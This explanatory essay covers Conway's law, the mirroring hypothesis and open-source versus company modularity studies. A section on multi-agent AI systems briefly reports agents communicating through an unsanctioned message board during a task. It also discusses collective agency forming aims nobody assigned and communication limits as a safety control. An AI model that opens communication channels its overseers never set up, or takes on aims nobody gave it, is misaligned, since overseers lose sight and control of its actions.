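# Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis: how an organization's communication shapes what it makes, and what this implies for groups of AI agents

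## What Conway's law says and where it came from

Conway's law holds that the structure of what an organization designs will copy the pattern of communication among its designers. It is named after Melvin Conway, a computer scientist who was managing a research group at the computer maker Univac when the idea appeared in print. Conway wrote in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organizations that design systems "are constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication ..." of those organizations. He used "system" broadly to mean any whole that somebody makes out of diverse parts, including a weapon, a computer program, a treaty and even the official explanation of an airplane crash.

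Conway's simplest example is a contract research firm that had eight people to write two compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. After initially estimating the difficulty and time involved, the firm assigned five people to the compiler for the language COBOL and three to the one for ALGOL. The finished COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. This is weak evidence for his law, since a harder job may need both more people and more phases, and Conway did not try to separate that explanation from his own.

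Programmers usually repeat the law in a form close to this anecdote. According to the *Conway's Law* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, four groups working on a compiler will produce a four-pass compiler. That version mentions only the number of groups, but Conway's sentence is about communication structure, meaning who can exchange information with whom. Two groups on an organization chart may talk all day or never. Conway noted that the chart resembles the communication structure to the extent that protocol confines people to talking along lines of command, as in a military-style organization. Conway also expected systems to mirror the communication structure more strongly in larger organizations, because they are less flexible.

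### A rejected paper and its name

Conway first sent the paper to the *Harvard Business Review* in 1967. He later recalled that the journal rejected it because he had not proved his thesis, and he has since remarked that the rejection reflects differing notions of proof more than it reflects on the paper. The paper does give a short argument, which starts from the agreement that two teams must reach before their parts can connect. Conway then sent it to *Datamation*, a leading computer magazine of the time, which printed it in April 1968. The editors' summary on the contents page was "The design is usually structured exactly like the planning organization" (Datamation, 1968), so the shift from communication structure to organization chart began in the same issue as the paper.

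According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Larry L. Constantine*, a short biography of a pioneer of structured software design, George Mealy coined the name "Conway's law" in July 1968 at a symposium on modular programming, three months after Conway's paper came out. Conway credits the name to Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks popularized it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on running software projects, though his quotation of the law has "systems" where Conway had written "designs". Brooks also passed on the paper's practical lesson: the first design is almost never the right one, so an organization that wants to be free to change its design must be ready to change itself.

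Conway hoped the idea would be applied well beyond software. In a note he added 42 years after publication, he named poverty in the United States as his favorite application and invited readers to consider how the structures of the country's various governments affect their approach to jobs, housing, education and health care.

A similar idea appeared in management research in 1967, when the sociologist James Thompson argued that, because people can take in only a limited amount of information, an organization should put those whose tasks depend on one another in the same place, have them communicate more with each other than with outsiders, and give them a common way of settling disputes. Colfer and Baldwin traced this history in *The mirroring hypothesis* (2016) and found no evidence that Thompson and Conway knew of each other. Thompson asked how to fit an organization to its work, whereas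 Conway asked how an existing organization would affect the work it produced.

Management scholars now treat both as versions of the mirroring hypothesis, the claim that ties between people will (or should) correspond to the technical dependencies in their work. In this literature, a tie may be a channel of communication, a shared office or a shared employer, partly because researchers can observe offices and employers far more easily than conversations. By 2016 Colfer and Baldwin had 142 empirical studies to review, so researchers had at least begun to gather the kind of proof that the *Harvard Business Review* had found lacking.

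### The vocabulary, in a small online shop

Suppose three teams build a small online shop. The catalogue team makes the product pages and keeps the prices, the checkout team makes the basket and takes payment, and the delivery team tracks stock and sends out parcels. The shop is the system, and its parts include the price table, the search box, the payment form and the table of shipping rates.

The basket adds up prices, so if the catalogue team starts storing them in cents instead of whole euros, the basket will charge a hundred times too much until the checkout team changes it. This is a technical dependency, meaning that a change to one part may require a change to another. A dependency can run in only one direction, as it does here, since the checkout team can redesign the basket page without affecting the price table.

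The two teams can keep such accidents rare by agreeing on an interface, the way two parts of a system connect. For example, they might agree that the basket sends a product number and gets back an amount in cents, tax included. The word was new enough in 1968 that Conway introduced it as a term "becoming popular among systems people" and compared an interface to a plug or flange.

The shop's payment form, card check and refund page all depend on one another, while the rest of the shop needs little from them beyond knowing whether the customer has paid. Together they form a module, which is a part with many dependencies inside it and few between it and the rest of the system.

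The catalogue and checkout teams share an office. The delivery team works in another city and speaks to the catalogue team once a month and to the checkout team not at all. Conway's law leads us to expect a similar gap between the checkout and delivery parts of the shop. Prices and basket will fit together well, but the checkout page will probably charge every customer one flat shipping fee, because nobody at checkout worked out with the delivery team how the basket could look up a parcel's weight. A fee based on weight might have been a better design, but the teams never considered it because nobody was in a position to propose it.

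The last term, information hiding, comes from the software engineer David Parnas. It means dividing work so that the makers of one module need not know how the others work inside. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line made by moving words from the front to the back, and prints them all in alphabetical order. The conventional division made each step a module: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting, and printing. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others, such as how the computer stores the lines. Parnas pointed out that if the programmers later changed how the lines were stored, they would have to change every module under the conventional division but only one under the alternative.

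The alternative also let the groups start separate work much earlier, because they needed to agree on little more than the names of some functions and the kinds of value these take. With the conventional division, they had to design detailed table formats together before anyone could get far. In the shop, the catalogue team can move its prices from a spreadsheet to a database without telling anyone, as long as the basket still gets its amount in cents. Conway had described how communication limits what people can design, and Parnas's advice amounts to choosing a design that requires less communication.

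Parnas used "module" to mean a "responsibility assignment", a piece of work given to a person or group, and pointed out that his two ways of dividing a program could in principle produce the same program once assembled. If a module is whatever one team is assigned to make, then modules match teams by definition. Researchers can test the mirroring hypothesis only if they identify modules by tracing technical dependencies and separately examine who communicates with whom.

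### AI agents and who may message whom

The shop's owner might one day replace the three teams with AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of actions. It works in a loop, which *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into observation, reasoning and action. For example, an agent reads a file, works out what to change, edits the file, and then reads the result of a test. Several agents working on one task make a multi-agent system. Whoever sets one up has to decide what each agent is for, which tools it gets, which agents interact, what they exchange, and how control passes between them.

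Engineers call the communication structure of a group of agents its communication topology. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four usual forms, following a classification by Guo and colleagues. In a layered system, each tier of agents passes its results to the next. In a centralized system, a coordinating agent communicates with all the others. In a decentralized system, agents message one another directly. In a system with a shared message pool, all agents post to and read from a common store.

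The rules can be much more detailed than that. In *Allen* (2025), a multi-agent architecture, an agent can start a conversation at any time with agents on the same task and can specify whether it needs a reply. It can communicate with other agents only through a shared record of the task's state. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a network in which all of one person's agents communicate through a broker, a program that relays their messages. The owner can set any agent to connected, receive-only, send-only or fully isolated, among other states, and the agents are not allowed to read each other's complete memory.

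Managers don't have this kind of control over people, who can always talk over lunch. Even with agents, the control is incomplete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts by AI agents on a German message board. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, used the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task, although nobody had set it up for them.

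Conway's law extends fairly easily to groups of AI agents, at least as a prediction. *The Specification Gap* (2026), a study of coding agents, explicitly treats the set of agents as the organization and the specification they share as its communication. Some designers have gone further and copied human firms. MetaGPT gives its agents the roles of architect, engineer and tester and has them pass each other structured documents, while ChatDev simulates a software company whose members talk by chat.

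### Structure and aims

Conway's sentence is only about how communication shapes a product's structure, and so is nearly all the research that followed from it. The sentence does not cover whether communication also shapes the objective the product serves, though it is easy to read it as if it did.

Suppose the shop's owner wants customers who come back. The checkout team is told to increase completed purchases, and the delivery team is told to cut postage costs. To meet these narrower aims, or sub-goals, the checkout team doesn't show the shipping fee until the last page, and the delivery team picks the slowest carrier. Both teams hit their targets, but the shop now favors quick sales and cheap postage over repeat custom. This is the objective served, meaning the aims and trade-offs that the combined output reflects, whether or not anyone chose them. A shop with exactly the same modules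 and interfaces could have shown the fee on the first page and used a faster carrier, so we can't tell what a system is for from how it is divided into parts. Evidence that communication shapes those parts therefore does not yet show that it shapes the system's aims.

The question about aims matters in practice for AI agents, because some people who worry about safety would restrict what agents can communicate, hoping to stop a group of them from forming aims that nobody gave it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes the worry that several fairly simple agents could, without anyone intending it, come to act as one larger agent with abilities and aims that none of its members has.

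Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a standard kind of learning program with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the goal of maximizing reward, but together they behave as though they did. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent whenever treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. The designers of this program wanted it to maximize reward, but a group could also meet that test with a goal its designers did not want.

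It is hard to say how likely this is with present systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) described a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination, but had no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Riedl in which agents, prompted to reason about what the others might do, organized themselves into goal-directed units with stable roles that nobody had assigned. That is closer to collective agency, though a group can divide up its own roles and still be pursuing the task it was given. Some of the concern is about the number of agents. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected millions of autonomous agents to produce "emergent patterns/behavior we never foresaw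 or intended".

Cutting the links between agents makes it harder for them to settle on a purpose of their own, but it also makes it harder for them to keep to a common purpose. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) treats the network among agents, and how much each remembers, as design variables that affect whether a group converges on one convention or splits into local ones. Conventions are narrower than aims, but if aims behave similarly, an owner who cuts the link between a shop's checkout agent and its delivery agent makes the two less likely to take up a new purpose together, and more likely to each pursue its own sub-goal at the expense of what the owner wanted.

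## Conway's argument from interfaces to structure

Conway supported his law with a short argument about interfaces, and he called this argument a "proof", in quotation marks. He drew both the system and the organization as graphs, meaning dots with lines between them. In the system's graph, each dot is a part and each line is a link through which two parts affect each other's working. In the organization's graph, each dot is a design group and each line is a channel of communication.

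The argument starts from the fact that somebody designed every part, so for any part x we can name the group X that designed it. If two parts x and y are linked, X and Y must have agreed on an interface, since otherwise the parts would not fit together. They had to communicate to agree, so either X and Y had a channel between them or they were the same group.

To put this formally, let f be the map that takes each part to the team that designed it. Conway's conclusion is that, for any parts x and y:

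if there is a link between x and y, then f(x) = f(y), or there is a channel between f(x) and f(y).

It follows that two teams that did not communicate cannot have designed parts that connect. Mathematicians call a map that preserves connections a graph homomorphism, and Conway himself used the term "homomorphism". The conclusion doesn't show which way causation runs, because it would also hold for a firm that organized its teams to fit an existing design.

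The textbook definition of a homomorphism is slightly stricter than the condition given above. It requires two linked parts to go to two different teams, so no team could design two parts that connect. Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Conway's law, revised from a mathematical viewpoint* and restate the law using the weaker condition. They also take Conway to have excluded communication inside a team, but that reading seems too strict, since Conway described the groups X and Y as "not necessarily distinct".

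Some map always satisfies the weaker condition, because we can assign every part to a single team, whether or not that team designed it. The law therefore has content only if f records who actually designed each part. If one person designed everything, the condition rules nothing out, and the program can be as tangled as they like. Matsutani and colleagues think this matches most programmers' experience of small projects, and suggest the beginnings of the Linux operating system as a possible example. The condition also rules nothing out for a group in which everybody talks to everybody, so the law constrains a design only when some of the designers have no channel between them.

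### Six parts and three teams

The online shop illustrates how much one missing channel rules out. Suppose each of the three teams makes two parts of the shop. Team A (checkout) makes the basket and the payment form, Team B (catalogue) makes the price table and the search box, and Team C (delivery) makes the stock count and the table of shipping rates. A talks to B and B talks to C, but A and C never talk.

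Six parts make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so there are 15 possible links:

| Who would have to agree | Possible links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One team with itself | 3 | basket and payment form |
| A and B, who have a channel | 4 | basket and price table |
| B and C, who have a channel | 4 | search box and stock count |
| A and C, who have none | 4 | basket and shipping rates |

The three links inside teams and the eight along channels are possible, but nobody is in a position to design the four between A and C properly.

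If a design is a choice of which links to make, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns. Without the four A–C links there are 2^11 = 2,048, or one in sixteen. Most of the missing patterns would make a terrible shop, so this fraction doesn't measure how much the owner loses. But it illustrates Conway's claim that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". Many designs would meet any given requirement, and choosing the teams rules some of them out before the design work has properly started.

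In the shop, a weight-based shipping fee is one of the discarded designs, because it needs a link between the basket and the shipping rates. Matsutani and colleagues call a system built without such a link truncated, meaning the ideal system with some pieces or connections left out. They worry that an organization may build a truncated system without noticing.

The teams could work around the gap, but doing so would affect the design. Team B talks to both of the others, so its price table could fetch each product's shipping fee from team C's rates and pass it to the basket along with the price. Customers would then pay for shipping by weight, but the price table would be handling shipping, which it probably wouldn't do if A and C shared an office.

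The owner could also leave the channels alone and give the table of shipping rates to team A. The basket and the rates would then belong to one team, and the number of links without a channel would fall from four to three. One of those three would be new, because the stock count and the shipping rates, both previously designed by team C, would now have designers who don't talk to each other. Matsutani and colleagues remark that management seems to consist of choosing between such assignments.

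### Why the two structures need not be identical

In their textbook *Structured Design* (1979), Edward Yourdon and Larry Constantine reported a stronger version of the law, in which the structure of any system is isomorphic to the structure of the organization that designed it. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names on the dots. Coplien attributed this version to Conway himself in the talk summary *Organization and Architecture*. Conway did claim that the graphs are identical, but only where each part had its own design group. Where one group designed several parts, he expected the organization's graph to be the system's graph with those parts merged into a single dot.

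The argument about interfaces does not fully establish even the collapsed version. It shows that every link has a corresponding channel, but for the two structures to match exactly, every channel must also have a corresponding link. Conway did argue for this, reasoning that if x and y have no link, their designers had nothing to negotiate and so have no channel between them. But in the shop, the payment form and the search box might have no link even though teams A and B talk every day about the basket and the price table. People also talk for reasons unrelated to interfaces, so teams B and C could keep up a monthly call for years without linking any of their parts.

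If Conway's argument is right, opening a new channel can only add to the designs a group is able to produce. If the product's structure had to be identical to the group's communication structure, a new channel would put a new link into the product, and a manager who wanted a simple product would have a reason to keep teams apart. Conway's argument doesn't provide that reason, though there may be others.

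### Conway's own examples

Conway's best-known example fits his argument badly. Five people wrote a COBOL compiler that ran in five phases, and three wrote an ALGOL compiler that ran in three. If the five people on the COBOL compiler all talked to each other, they had ten channels, but five phases that run one after another need only about four links, since each phase hands its results to the next. The homomorphism would also have allowed the same five people to write a compiler in two phases or nine. If the match in numbers was more than a coincidence, it probably had another cause, such as a manager dividing the job into as many pieces as there were people to do it.

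Conway later gave a different reason why early compilers had so many phases. In an interview (Amundsen and Conway, 2016), he recalled that the committee of government and manufacturers' representatives that produced the first COBOL specification in 1959 thought of a compiler as one more data-processing system, like a payroll, that copied its work from tape to tape. His university's machines had only a couple of thousand characters of memory, so he set out to design a COBOL compiler that would do everything in one pass, which took him several years. People who thought of a compiler the way the committee did would presumably have written one in phases regardless of who talked to whom.

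The other famous example is about two military services whose commander-in-chief told them to develop a common weapon system. "After great effort they produced a copy of their organization chart," Conway wrote. He didn't name the weapon, so nobody can check the story. In a later talk on defense procurement, Conway (2013) gave a checkable example, the F-35 fighter plane. It has an Air Force version for ordinary runways, a Marine version for short takeoffs and vertical landings, and a Navy version for aircraft carriers. But services that operate from different places need different planes, however they communicate. The three versions also have an unusually large amount in common, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the design mirrored the divisions between the services.

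A less famous example in the 1968 paper fits the argument better. Three groups design the parts of a computer at work on a problem: the manufacturer's engineers design the hardware, the manufacturer's programmers write the system software, and the customer's programmers write the application program. Conway observed that hardware and software rarely "cooperate rather than merely tolerate each other", and that where they do, the manufacturer's engineers and programmers have a similarly good relationship. This example pairs one interface with one communication channel. Somebody could test it by comparing manufacturers, although Conway offered no names or figures.

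### Connecting parts without a conversation

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the designers of two linked parts must have negotiated with each other. Teams often connect their work to an interface that already exists. The online shop, for example, works in web browsers whose makers have never heard of it, because the shop's programmers and the browser makers follow the same published standards.

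A programmer can also read someone else's code and write something to fit it. Softpanorama's web page *Conway law* imagines Joe, who has written part of a program, and Jane, who needs to add features to it. Jane is afraid of breaking Joe's code, so she leaves it alone and writes a new piece that inherits everything his does. Her piece depends on his, but she could have written it without speaking to him. The program still has a seam between Joe's work and Jane's, as we would expect from Conway's law, but the seam comes from Jane's caution.

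Two teams could also agree on an interface by luck. If each chooses between two units of measurement by tossing a coin, they will agree half the time. With ten such choices, they will agree on all of them about once in 1,024 attempts. Real teams do better because they have similar training and habits, but luck alone is unlikely to produce a large interface that works.

A defender of the law might reasonably answer that standards, specifications and readable code are communication too. *The Specification Gap* treats a shared specification as communication. It draws on the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's method, Design by Contract, in which each part's specification states what must be true before another part uses it, what the part guarantees afterwards, and what stays true throughout. The paper describes such specifications as contracts between modules that people develop independently.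 A team that has one can often do without a meeting.

*Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) stretches Conway's law further. Open-source projects have no managers to impose boundaries between parts, yet many keep a coherent structure, which looks like an exception to the law. Drawing on data from 50 systems, the paper proposes that as a project matures, its established interfaces increasingly filter what people can contribute. It concludes that open-source projects satisfy the law "through a different mechanism", because the architecture imposes the constraints that an organization imposes elsewhere. This may well be how mature projects stay coherent, but Conway's law is the claim that who can talk to whom constrains the design. If the existing product constrains it instead, these projects don't satisfy the law.

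Counting documents as communication causes a similar problem. If everybody who reads a public standard has a channel to everybody else who reads it, the organization's graph soon connects every pair of people, and such a graph is compatible with any design. The law could then never fail, but it would also predict nothing. Conway admitted in a footnote that his claim "may be trivial, hinging on the definition of meaningful negotiation". Alternatively, he wrote in the same footnote, the claim may rest on the observation that a design group will almost never compromise its own design to suit another group unless it absolutely has to. That observation is about how people behave, so it could turn out to be false.

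It seems better to define a channel narrowly, as a two-way exchange in which either team can ask the other to change something. The web standard is then a real counterexample, and the "must" in Conway's proof is too strong. The argument still supports a weaker but useful claim. Without a channel, teams can connect their parts only through interfaces that already exist or that one side has published, and they can't get a new interface designed to suit them both. In the shop, the checkout team could read the delivery team's table of rates if somebody had posted it. But if the table gave rates by parcel size and the basket recorded only weights, the checkout team couldn't ask the delivery team for rates by weight.

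### Why large systems come apart

Conway used his argument to explain why large systems tend to "disintegrate" during development, which he thought was especially evident in the big military information systems of the previous dozen years. He described three steps. First, the initial designers realize that the system will be large, and pressure from their organization leads them to assign too many people to it. Second, managers organize these people in the conventional way, and communication among them breaks up. Third, because of the homomorphism, the structure of the system reflects the breakup. Conway thought that people could control the first two steps, but that the third followed automatically.

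Conway spent much of the paper explaining why overstaffing is so tempting. When a design becomes almost too complicated for its first designer to understand, the designer can either struggle to simplify it or start delegating. Delegating is safer, because a manager who misses the deadline without having used all the available resources will look incompetent. Similarly, a manager may choose an established firm over a small new contractor with an attractive and much cheaper plan, because if the established firm fails, everyone will conclude that the problem was hard. Conway noted in passing that such incentives can lead to choices that subvert the sponsor's intent.

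Accounting makes matters worse by treating two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as equal resources because they cost about the same. Conway expected the two groups to design different systems because they can't communicate in the same way, and he thought the two people, if well chosen, would design the better one.

A hundred people can't communicate as two people do, partly because the number of possible channels grows much faster than the number of people. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 possible channels, or roughly half the square of n. Two people have one, the eight compiler writers had 28, and a hundred people have 4,950. Nobody can keep up 99 conversations and also get work done, so the organization has to restrict who talks to whom. If it does so in the military style, where everyone except the commander has one superior and people talk only along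 lines of command, a hundred people have 99 channels, which is 2% of the possible number. If each person designed one part, only 99 of the 4,950 possible links between parts would be between parts whose designers talk to each other. No real system needs anything like 4,950 links, but those 99 are unlikely to include all the ones it does need, because lines of command also have to serve purposes such as supervision.

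In *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, a 2020 commentary, Colyer concluded that every person you add reduces your design options. This is slightly too strong. Adding someone who can talk to everyone rules out no designs, and the options shrink only when the group grows so large that some members stop talking to one another.

Conway gave no data on how often large systems disintegrate in this way. When he returned to the subject in a 2013 talk, he used the F-35 as his case study and concluded that complexity is "toxic". The plane was due to carry about 9 million lines of code, compared with 2 million in its predecessor, and the program was about six years behind its original schedule. But Conway blamed the delay mainly on the decision to start producing planes before testing was finished, which meant many would need refitting. An organization with excellent communication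 could make the same mistake, so the delay is poor evidence for the homomorphism.

### Cutting a channel does not remove a dependency

Conway's argument is about which connections designers can make. It does not show that unconnected parts don't need a connection. Suppose the shop charges its flat shipping fee and the carrier doubles its prices. Somebody has to raise the fee at checkout, even though no code connects it to the table of shipping rates. This is a technical dependency with no interface to handle it, so nobody at checkout will hear about the new prices until the shop has lost some money. Cutting a communication channel removes the chance to negotiate an interface, but often leaves the dependency in place.

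Conway had watched this happen before he wrote his paper. In 1962 and 1963 he was an Air Force officer working on the purchase of very large computer systems. He told Amundsen and Conway's audience that each purchase went through about five stages over several years, and that conflict-of-interest rules barred the team at one stage from designing for the next. So one group chose the hardware without any contact with the people who would write the software, and those people ended up with a machine that "just wasn't appropriate". This is another case of two linked parts whose designers never negotiated, since the programmers had to write software for whatever machine had been chosen.

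In other cases, people build both parts and only later discover that they don't match. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team had used American units and another had used metric units for a key spacecraft operation. The loss is better evidence of how a dependency behaves when an interface fails than of Conway's law, which Softpanorama says it illustrates. Navigating the spacecraft depended on the two teams' numbers agreeing, whether or not anyone had checked them. Edward Weiler, then head of space science at NASA, blamed the agency's failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

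People tend to discover mismatches like this when they put the parts together. *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, a 1999 case study by Herbsleb and Grinter of Bell Laboratories, examined a software project spread over several sites. Integration, when developers assemble the components, was the hardest part. Coordination problems were far worse between sites than within them, which Herbsleb and Grinter attributed largely to the breakdown of informal communication. Their related article, *Architectures, coordination, and distance* (1999), added that common but unexpected events can stretch a project's communication to the breaking point. A plan for the interfaces can't help much with events that nobody foresaw when writing it. One case study can't tell us how often this happens, but it does show that components still have to work together after communication between their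 makers has broken down, which the homomorphism leaves out.

The same gap may explain why some reorganizations disappoint. *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022) observes that more and more organizations change their teams to get the system they want, but still don't get it. It argues that they fail because they overlook the properties of the system itself.

Removing a dependency requires changing either the design, for example by Parnas's information hiding, or the circumstances that create the dependency. The shop's delivery team could sign a contract with a carrier that charged the same price for every parcel. A parcel's weight would then make no difference at checkout, and while the contract lasted, the shop would lose very little by having two teams that never talk.

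## Similar programs built by different kinds of organization

If Conway was right, two groups that communicate differently will often design different systems for the same job. Few companies would pay two groups to build the same complex product just so that researchers could compare the results, but volunteers write open-source programs that do much the same work as the programs companies sell. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak used pairs of such programs to test the mirroring hypothesis in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (2012).

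MacCormack and colleagues sorted organizations by how closely each binds its members together. In what they called a tightly coupled organization, such as a small company team, people share explicit goals, work in one place and answer to a boss. In a loosely coupled one, such as a big open-source project, anyone can join, contributors live in many countries and have their own goals, and nobody has formal authority over them. The researchers predicted that loosely coupled organizations would make more modular programs. If the job alone determined the design, the two programs in a pair would have similar structures.

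This prediction goes further than Conway's argument, which explains why volunteers who never meet would make few connections between their parts, but not why a team in one office would make many. If everyone talks to each other, his argument allows any design. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that a team like this solves problems face to face and improves a program's performance by letting one module take advantage of the inner workings of another.

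### Measuring how far a change could spread

Comparing the programs required a number for how modular each one was. The comparison used source files, the text files in which programmers write a program. A source file contains functions, which are named pieces of code that other code can call to do a task. If a function in file A calls a function in file B, then A depends on B. A code-analysis tool can list all these calls automatically, which isn't possible for a physical product.

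Dependencies form chains, so counting the calls isn't enough. If A calls C and C calls E, a change to E may force a change to C, which may then force one to A. The paper illustrates the method with six files, where A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. We can record these calls in a square matrix M with one row and one column for each file. The entry in row A and column B is 1 because A calls B, and entries are 0 where there is no call, so M has five 1s.

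Multiplying M by itself finds the two-step chains. The entry of M^2 in row i and column j is the sum, over every file k, of

(entry of M in row i, column k) × (entry of M in row k, column j).

Each product is 1 only if i calls k and k calls j, so the sum counts the two-step routes from i to j. M^3 counts three-step routes, and so on. MacCormack and colleagues also include M^0, which has 1s only on the diagonal, so that each file counts as depending on itself.

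| Matrix | What it finds | Filled cells | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| M^0 | each file itself | 6 | A–A, B–B, C–C, D–D, E–E, F–F |
| M^1 | direct calls | 5 | A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E, E–F |
| M^2 | two-step chains | 3 | A–D, A–E, C–F |
| M^3 | three-step chains | 1 | A–F |
| M^4 | four-step chains | 0 | none |

The last step combines these into a single visibility matrix, which has a filled cell wherever any of the powers has one. The propagation cost is the share of its cells that are filled, which in the example is 15 of 36, or about 42%.

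Propagation cost is therefore the average share of files that a change to one file could reach. In the example, a change to F could reach four files (F, E, C and A), while a change to A could reach only A. The average over all six files is 2.5, again 42% of the total.

One extra call can raise the propagation cost a lot. If F also called A, then A, C, E and F would form a loop, and a change to any of them could reach all the others. The number of direct calls would rise only from five to six, but 27 of the 36 cells would be filled, for a propagation cost of 75%. The propagation cost measures only how far changes could spread. Many changes, such as making a function faster without altering its results, never spread beyond the file they are in.

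### The six comparisons

Many open-source projects have only one or two developers, so MacCormack and colleagues studied only widely used open-source programs with at least 300 source files. Company programs were harder to obtain, because firms guard their code. For some products, the researchers used the first version a company released under an open-source license. They classed the organization behind the database Berkeley DB as tightly coupled, even though the program's license had always been open, because a handful of people working closely together wrote it. This seems right, since the hypothesis is about organizations, not licenses.

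The study compares products in five categories. Solaris was about twice the size of the Linux version paired with it, so the study includes a second comparison of operating systems that are similar in size.

| Product | Loosely coupled | Propagation cost | Tightly coupled | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial software | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
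| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | XNU (Apple) | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The loosely coupled organization's program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison. The largest difference was a factor of six according to the published abstract, which matches the figures, though the manuscript version gives eight. A change to an average file could affect about 2,700 files in Solaris and about 480 in Linux 2.6.8.

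The number of direct calls explains little of the difference in propagation cost. Gnumeric has more direct calls for its size than StarCalc but less than half the propagation cost. The difference comes mostly from how the calls are arranged. GnuCash consists of many small modules plus one block of common files that much of the program uses, whereas MyBooks has one large central module whose files depend heavily on each other. Programmers may not notice such dependencies. Berkeley DB looks more modular than it is because its files are sorted into many very small groups, and MacCormack and colleagues remark that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular.

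If both kinds of organization were equally likely to make the more modular program, the chance that the loosely coupled one would do so in all five categories is 0.5^5, or about 3%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but only a result of five out of five could have met it, because the chance of at least four out of five is 6 in 32, or about 19%.

The calculation also assumes that the categories are independent, which is doubtful. StarWriter and StarCalc are parts of one company's office suite, so whatever habits tangled one program's code probably tangled the other's. Counting them as one case raises the probability to 0.5^4, or about 6%.

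MacCormack and colleagues also tested statistically whether files in one program of each pair tend to have a wider reach than files in the other. All the differences were significant. But this only shows that the two programs differ, and two programs for the same job may differ a lot for reasons unrelated to organization. *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) measured three students' solutions to the same assignment, a program for making questionnaires, and found propagation costs of 25%, 37% and 51%. These programs are tiny, so we can't apply the numbers directly to larger ones. Still, each had a single designer, so communication between designers can't explain the factor of two between them. The spreadsheet gap, a factor of 2.3, isn't much larger, although the other gaps are.

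Using files as the unit creates a further problem. Suppose one file contains two unrelated functions, p and q. If file X calls p, and q calls file Y, the matrix shows a chain from X to Y, although a change to Y couldn't reach X by that route. Programmers who put more into each file will therefore tend to get a higher propagation cost. The paper considered whether file size could bias its results and concluded that the differences between the two groups were not consistent enough to matter. However, in three of the comparisons (financial software, word processors and databases) the company's files were about two and a half times as long, and these three have the largest ratios. File length may well account for part of the gap there, but it can't easily account for all of it, since Linux and XNU have files of similar length and still differ by a factor of 3.4.

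### The spreadsheet that didn't fit

Gnumeric's propagation cost of 23.6% is at least twice that of any other program on the loosely coupled side. This may be because spreadsheets need a more tightly connected design than other programs. StarCalc, the other spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost in the table, which fits this explanation.

MacCormack and colleagues preferred another explanation, that Gnumeric's organization wasn't really loose. They counted the names in its change log, a record of who changed what in each version. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, four had made about 70%, and nine about 90%. In the Apache web server, an open-source project with a propagation cost below 1%, the busiest person had made less than 7% of the changes and the top four less than 25%. They concluded that a few people had in effect built Gnumeric, and that its higher propagation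 cost was what the mirroring hypothesis would predict.

The idea is reasonable, but they had it only after seeing the result. If Gnumeric's organization was tightly coupled, the spreadsheet pair no longer compares a loose organization with a tight one. That leaves only four categories, which brings the probability back up to 6%. If Gnumeric's organization was loosely coupled, the pair counts, but the anomaly needs another explanation.

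A program's design may also shape the organization that builds it. Gnumeric had more than 50 contributors at its peak and later only 10 to 15. MacCormack and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the design may have driven people away, because newcomers had to understand far more of the program than in other open-source projects before they could safely change anything.

### Limits on communication, or a design meant to attract volunteers

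Even if the difference between the two kinds of organization is real, Conway's explanation is one of two that the study offers. On that explanation, volunteers rarely meet, so they make fewer connections between modules, and the program becomes modular without anyone deciding it should.

The other explanation is that programmers deliberately choose the design. An open-source project needs volunteers, and volunteers can contribute only if they can understand one part without studying the rest. A company with a paid team needs this less and may prefer a design that runs faster. MacCormack and colleagues think both explanations probably apply, with the founder's choices mattering most early on and the organization mattering more as a project grows. By the time they wrote, people other than Linus Torvalds, the founder, had written 95% of Linux.

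They add a variation that requires no planning. Suppose open-source founders publish both modular and tangled designs, and volunteers join only the projects they find easy to work on. The projects that grow large will then be modular, even if the average new project isn't. Since the study included only large, successful projects, it can't distinguish this from the other explanations. Some projects may also have started with an advantage, since *The Role of Modularity in Free/Open Source Software Development* reports that some successful open-source projects inherited modular architectures.

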